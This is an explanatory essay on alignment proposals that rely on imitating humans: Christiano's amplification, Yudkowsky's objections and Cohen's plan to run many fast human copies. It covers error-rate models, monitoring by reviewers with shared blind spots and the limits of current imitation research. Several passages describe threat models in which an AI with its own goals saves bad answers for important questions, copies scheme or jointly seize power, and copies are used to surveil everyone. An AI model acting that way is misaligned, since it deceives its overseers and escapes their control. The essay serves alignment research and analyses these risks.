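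Yudkowsky cared about the type of error in a copy as well as its size. He would trust a copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower, but he would not trust one merely because people could not tell it from a human. Such a copy could have any harmful property that people are unable to detect, just as a program that solves a Rubik's Cube could also use the computer's memory to send hidden phone signals. Imitation had first attracted him because an exact copy would add no such property.

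A simple model shows how much detection matters. Suppose the person uses b subanswers for each answer and notices and repairs a share c of the bad ones. A single bad subanswer that slips through spoils the whole answer, and each copy also adds mistakes of its own in a share δ of its answers. If the original person makes no mistakes, the share of bad answers starts at e₁ = δ and then follows

eₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − c)eₙ)^b.

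With ten subanswers and one new mistake per thousand answers, the share of bad answers is:

| Bad subanswers the person catches | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.1% | 67% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 51% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.19% | 0.2% |

As long as errors are rare, each round multiplies the existing error rate by about b(1 − c). If that number is below 1, the error rate levels off, and if it is above 1, the rate grows until errors are common. Ordinary errors may belong in the bottom row, because a person will often notice that a dinner for 200 guests cannot cost £22, but Yudkowsky's hidden faults belong in the top row. The model also assumes that errors are independent, whereas an AI with a goal of its own could save its bad answers for the questions that matter most.

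Christiano accepted much of this. He did not think perfect imitation was plausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", and wanted a system that could be much less capable without becoming misaligned. He intended to catch the dangerous errors with two further techniques. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning looks for harmful side effects. The other technique was to train against a model's worst behaviour instead of its average behaviour. Christiano wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either turned out to be impossible. By 2018, imitation was therefore only one part of his safety argument.

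Yudkowsky's other main objection would apply even to perfect copies. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and then stop. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks, without blindly following the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood. If none of the workers understands the plan, none can notice that it is harmful, so their good intentions do not make the whole system good. Christiano replied that he did not claim safe parts always make a safe whole. He thought misalignment came from particular optimization pressures, and he aimed to combine weak agents without introducing those pressures.

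The amount of information that each participant sees affects both objections. Saunders described how an attack, such as a misleading argument or a blackmail threat, could corrupt the person who reads it and then spread through the tree in that person's answers. Limiting each person to very short messages leaves less room for an attack, but it also makes the participants more like Yudkowsky's workers, who follow rules without knowing what the rules are for. Hubinger doubted that such a restricted tree could do very much.

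Christiano proposed experiments to settle the disagreement about breaking up tasks. In the comments, a defender of the scheme was optimistic that there would be good demonstrations of people dividing up such work within one to two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, the defender reported reasonable progress on easier questions, though much slower than hoped. A sceptic in the same discussion thought large teams of scientists could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress if each member worked for a week, but had little hope if each worked for only ten minutes. So the dispute was largely about how much one participant needs to understand.

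### Models that copy assisted versions of themselves

Language model developers now use a roughly similar loop without the human. In the 2026 self-distillation experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, a model that can see a worked solution takes the place of the assisted human, and the same model without the solution learns from the version that has it. The training target is still the behaviour of a known system with extra help, so this step does not reward the model for its effects on the world.

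Much of the rest of the safety argument is missing. No person decides how to divide the problem or combine the answers, so the model has no human judgement to copy at that stage. The help also differs, because a fundraiser's assistants give her answers that she can check and combine, while a worked solution gives the teacher a result it did not have to reach. Kim and colleagues' overconfident model shows how copying an assisted demonstrator can fail in a single round.

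A demonstrator that merely thinks for longer causes similar trouble if the student is too weak. Li and colleagues found this with their smallest models but not their largest. This fits Christiano's worry that the team could become too capable for its student to imitate. It also suggests that the loop can work while the gap between team and student stays small, as it did in 2018, when the system moved on to larger problems only after the model matched at least 85 per cent of the team's answers.

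Some recent defenders of gradual progress use the same inductive argument without requiring imitation. They argue that an aligned model can help train and monitor a successor that is only slightly more capable, which can then do the same for the next. The process starts with an existing AI model instead of a person, and the successor does not have to resemble its overseer. The successor's safety then depends on whether the overseer can detect a bad goal in a system somewhat smarter than itself, the task Christiano had assigned to informed oversight.

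## Running many fast copies of an imitated human

One plan is to run many fast copies of an AI that imitates a human, each with only that person's abilities. For example, a hospital could run a thousand copies of its one good fundraiser, each thinking a hundred times as fast as she does. This is simpler than amplification, which aims to make each new AI more capable than the person who started the process.

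### What speed and number add

If N copies each run at k times human speed, they do N × k person-years of work in a calendar year. With N = 1,000 and k = 100, that comes to 100,000 person-years. If the copies worked continuously, they would match nearly 490,000 employees who each work 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Speed and number are not interchangeable. Suppose a research project takes W person-years, and a share s of the work has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. The project then takes

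W × (s + (1 − s)/N) / k years.

If W = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the thousand fast copies finish in about 1.1 years. A hundred thousand copies at ordinary speed do as much work per year but need a century, because the sequential part alone takes that long. Using more copies or faster ones doesn't shorten steps that happen outside the computer. If a donor takes a week to answer a letter, a copy running at 100 times human speed waits almost two years of its own time.

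The plan therefore suits work that is mostly thinking, such as research on AI alignment. The later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes as its milestone an AI that does this research at least as well as top human experts, whether or not it is a copy of a person. With such an AI, people could do the research at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster.

### Emulated brains and imitated behaviour

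The idea of running fast copies of a person is older than the debate about mimicry. In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer. Shulman (2012) pointed out in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that with abundant computing power, emulations could multiply extremely rapidly, run faster than people and create more capable successors. He thought it would be reassuring if the first emulations in wide use were mentally stable, loyal and humane.

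Yudkowsky (2016) turned this into a general problem in *Faithful simulation*, an Arbital page of 14 April. Given a physical process that would produce valuable and trustworthy information if it ran for long enough, such as a person thinking, the task is to compute a simulation that runs faster and is almost as valuable to use. Small errors can matter a great deal. In Yudkowsky's example, a slight but systematic mistake in modelling serotonin turns the scanned human into a psychopath.

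The copycat in *Against mimicry* learns from behaviour alone, unlike an emulation, which copies the mechanism that produces behaviour. The copycat's definition does not limit how fast it runs or how many copies there are. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky granted that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things", meaning long-lived exact copies of Christiano, but added that it could still go wrong as a civilization. He understood Christiano's actual scheme to let each simulated person work for only a day, because developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a month.

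Michael Cohen proposed the plan directly in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), where he asked whether enough fast imitations of people could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. To collect data, a group of people would live in a house with a computer and take turns responding to whatever appeared on it. The system would learn the household's policy, and developers would freeze it once they were satisfied. Cohen imagined the copies writing code, making money, managing one another and monitoring computers and individuals. He was fairly sure that seven billion copies would be enough, since they could watch everyone on Earth one to one. He thought further discussion might convince him that 1,000 would do, or that ten could earn enough to pay for a rapidly growing number of copies.

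One commenter suspected that this was really a question about emulation. A copy would have to cope with being able to duplicate itself, thinking faster on more hardware and never getting a hug, and the training data would cover none of this. An emulation would face the same new situations, but it would contain the machinery that produces a person's reactions to them, while an imitator would have to infer those reactions. Cohen's use of a household helps only with the lack of hugs, because the household's members have company and time off.

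### Strange conditions and great power

An accurate copy is only as safe as the person would be in its position. Wei Dai calls the ways people themselves may become unsafe "human safety problems". *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. AI could give people new powers, or put them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than their moral judgement can adapt.

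A thousand fast copies would be in such a position from the start. Nobody in the historical record that Cohen and Hutter cite had these advantages. Even a perfect copy may have reasons to turn against its original. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation might scheme if the original forced it to work constantly, and the largest figure calculated above assumes constant work.

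In the discussion of his proposal, Cohen replied that he thought strange experiences would not lead the copies to kill everyone if the training data came from well-adjusted people. He also described a version in which the system hands a decision to the real household whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from their answer. The outcome in an unfamiliar situation then depends on what the real people do when the system calls them in.

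Cohen also replied that the operators would control everything the copies see and could reward or punish them with very few resources. He called this a dictator's dream, and thought history showed that people can maintain power over very large populations. He conceded that it was "teetering at the edge of existential catastrophe", because the copies might experience something like imprisonment, but he hoped careful design of the training data could avoid that. Dai answered that no historical solution had been very robust, and that holding such power could corrupt the operators' own values. The second objection is a serious difficulty for Cohen's reply, which gives real people the kind of sudden power that Dai thinks they may handle badly.

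Calling in real people also costs speed. If the system hands over a share q of the work, and people do that share at normal speed, each copy's overall speed is

1 / ((1 − q)/k + q).

With k = 100 and q = 0.001, a copy runs at 91 times human speed, and the thousand copies keep about 91 people busy at any moment. In the simulated travel agency of Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked for help on about 4 per cent of its recommendations. At that rate, a copy runs at only about 20 times human speed, and the thousand copies keep about 800 people busy. The rate should fall with experience, but it would have to fall about fortyfold to reach 0.001. Cohen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hoque and others in which the imitator, once it started asking questions, continued until its estimated error had fallen substantially. It asked more questions in total but interrupted the human less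 often.

The people who step in can't read everything a fast copy has done. Cohen suggested they might review only its last hundred or so actions. He accepted that the copy would then behave like a programmer who has amnesia between steps and relies on notes, and he withdrew his suggestion that copies could learn new skills from a textbook.

### Rare lapses and shared blind spots

Suppose the person has one serious lapse per million person-days, or one in about 2,700 years. A thousand ordinary employees with the same rate would together have one about every 2.7 years. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would have one every ten days. For the copies to have only one a century, the rate would have to be one lapse per 3.65 billion person-days.

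Nobody could verify such a rate by watching people. Even if a thousand people worked every day for ten years without a lapse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8 per million person-days (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 30 lapses a year among the copies.

The obvious remedy is for copies to check one another's work. Let L be the number of lapses a year, n the number of reviewers and m the chance that a reviewer misses an ordinary lapse. Let β be the share of lapses that no copy can recognise, because all of them have the same blind spot. The number that get through is

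L × (β + (1 − β) mⁿ).

If L = 36.5 and m and β are both 0.1, one reviewer reduces the number to about 7 and a second to about 4. More reviewers cannot bring it below 3.65, because they all miss the same things. An independent human reviewer might catch some of these, but cannot read 36.5 million person-days of work a year.

Shared dispositions also affect the risk that copies seize power together. If each of a thousand different people has a 1 per cent chance of joining a plot, about ten will join, and the rest can stop them. A thousand copies of one person in the same circumstances may have a nearly 1 per cent chance of all joining. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* examines evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would coordinate well, but this would help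 its operators only while the group remained loyal to them.

Developers could copy many different people instead. Cohen's proposal allows for this by putting a label before each household's data, so one system learns from all the households and the operators choose which to imitate. This would reduce blind spots particular to one person. It would do less to prevent mistakes in the shared model, which could appear in every household's copy.

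### Errors that grow over a long run

A copy can also drift away from the person through small errors. Suppose it makes T decisions in a row and gets each one wrong with probability ε while it is in situations the person would have reached. Errors can compound, as they do in behavioural cloning, and in the worst case every decision after the first mistake is wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions is then at most

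ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of T. With 100 decisions a day and ε = 0.0001, the limit is half a wrong decision after a day but about 450 after a month. A copy at 100 times human speed gets through that month in about seven hours.

Cohen and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell with a bound of this kind, T²ε, in 2010. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the bound to Tε if the environment allows approximate recovery from mistakes. In the example, a bound of Tε allows only 0.3 wrong decisions in a month. In a method that Ross and others published in 2011, the human says what they would do in the situations the copy's own actions have led to, so the copy learns how to recover.

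Choosing when to ask the human reduces the number of answers needed. According to the same review, Judah and others reduced this number from the order of T³/ε to the order of T log(T³/ε). For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is a reduction from 100 billion to about 25,000.

Those results assume that the task restarts after each run, but a copy doing months of research cannot restart. For settings without restarts, Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on the total KL divergence between events under their imitator and events under the human, provided the true description of the human stays on the imitator's list. The main term of the limit grows as the number of steps to the power of 2/3, so making a run 1,000 times as long raises it only about 100-fold, and the average divergence per step goes to zero. But in the travel agency example, the constant multiplying this term is about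 6 × 10¹⁶, so the theorem shows only that slow growth is possible in principle.

Restarting each copy every morning would keep T small, but the copies would then have to pass their work on in notes. This raises the same doubts about dividing understanding among copies as trees of consulting copies do. Without restarts, after ten years at 100 times human speed, a copy would have lived for a thousand years, and there is no record of how a person thinks after that long.

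### Whether accurate copies would come too late

Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like the master Shuusaku that a scholar cannot tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would probably have to be smarter than any of them.

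The first AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive dangerously long before the first one capable of imitating a human exactly. Developers would also have to trust an extremely powerful system to do the imitating before they had any aligned system to help them. Christiano expected only a rougher copy, which would need a less powerful AI, but its safety would depend on which errors remained.

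Dai raised the same point about timing in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen answered with an estimate based on his view that a takeover requires a good model of people, so a dangerous system would need all the training an imitator needs and more. If the careful team has f times as much computing power as its most reckless rival, he estimated that it could be running at least f copies at about the time the rival succeeds. He expected the number to be much higher, because training takes far more computation than running the trained system, and the training hardware is free to run copies afterwards.

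Dai doubted that a takeover needs such an accurate model of people. The rival could also build a profitable AI for jobs that require little understanding of humans, and use the income to grow before the first good copy exists. Cohen agreed this was a good point. It weakens his estimate considerably, because f can shrink while the careful team is still training.

Emulation faces a similar objection. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan that might produce emulated humans before 2040. The plan is attractive because emulated alignment researchers could run faster. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that whole emulations require partial ones first, and that these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

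Developers have already added reinforcement learning to predictors that are not yet faithful copies of individuals, which favours Dai and Yudkowsky's view of the order of events.

### How well AI can imitate individuals now

The best-known attempt to copy particular people is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. On a long-running social survey, the copies matched the participants' answers about 69 per cent of the time. The participants matched their own answers about 81 per cent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Most reports quote 85 per cent, which is the first figure divided by the second.

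Copies given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored about 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points. The 85 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the copies captured 85 per cent of what makes each person different.

A program can also score higher than a person's self-consistency, the rate at which the person's own repeated answers agree. Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question 80 per cent of the time. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a program that always answers "yes" matches them 80 per cent of the time. Its score relative to self-consistency would be 0.80/0.68, or 118 per cent, even though it never gives the "no" that the person gives one time in five. A faithful copy has to give the rare answer at the right rate, and the argument that a copy is safe depends on rare actions.

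*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. In its main test, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was given the person's real earlier choices, so its mistakes could not accumulate.

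Results are weaker when researchers ask about new topics. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) built copies from extensive data on each person and compared them with the same people across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a copy's answers and those of the person it imitated averaged only about 0.2, and the copies' answers varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped show how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answers.

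All three projects measure short answers and choices, mostly in low-stakes situations. They do not test whether a copy can work on an unsolved problem for months, learn from its failures and stay recognisably like the person. They also do not test how it behaves when it suspects that it is a copy, manages hundreds of others or has an opportunity to take power. A direct test of the plan would record a researcher working on a long original project, start a copy from the same point, and compare their results and decisions.
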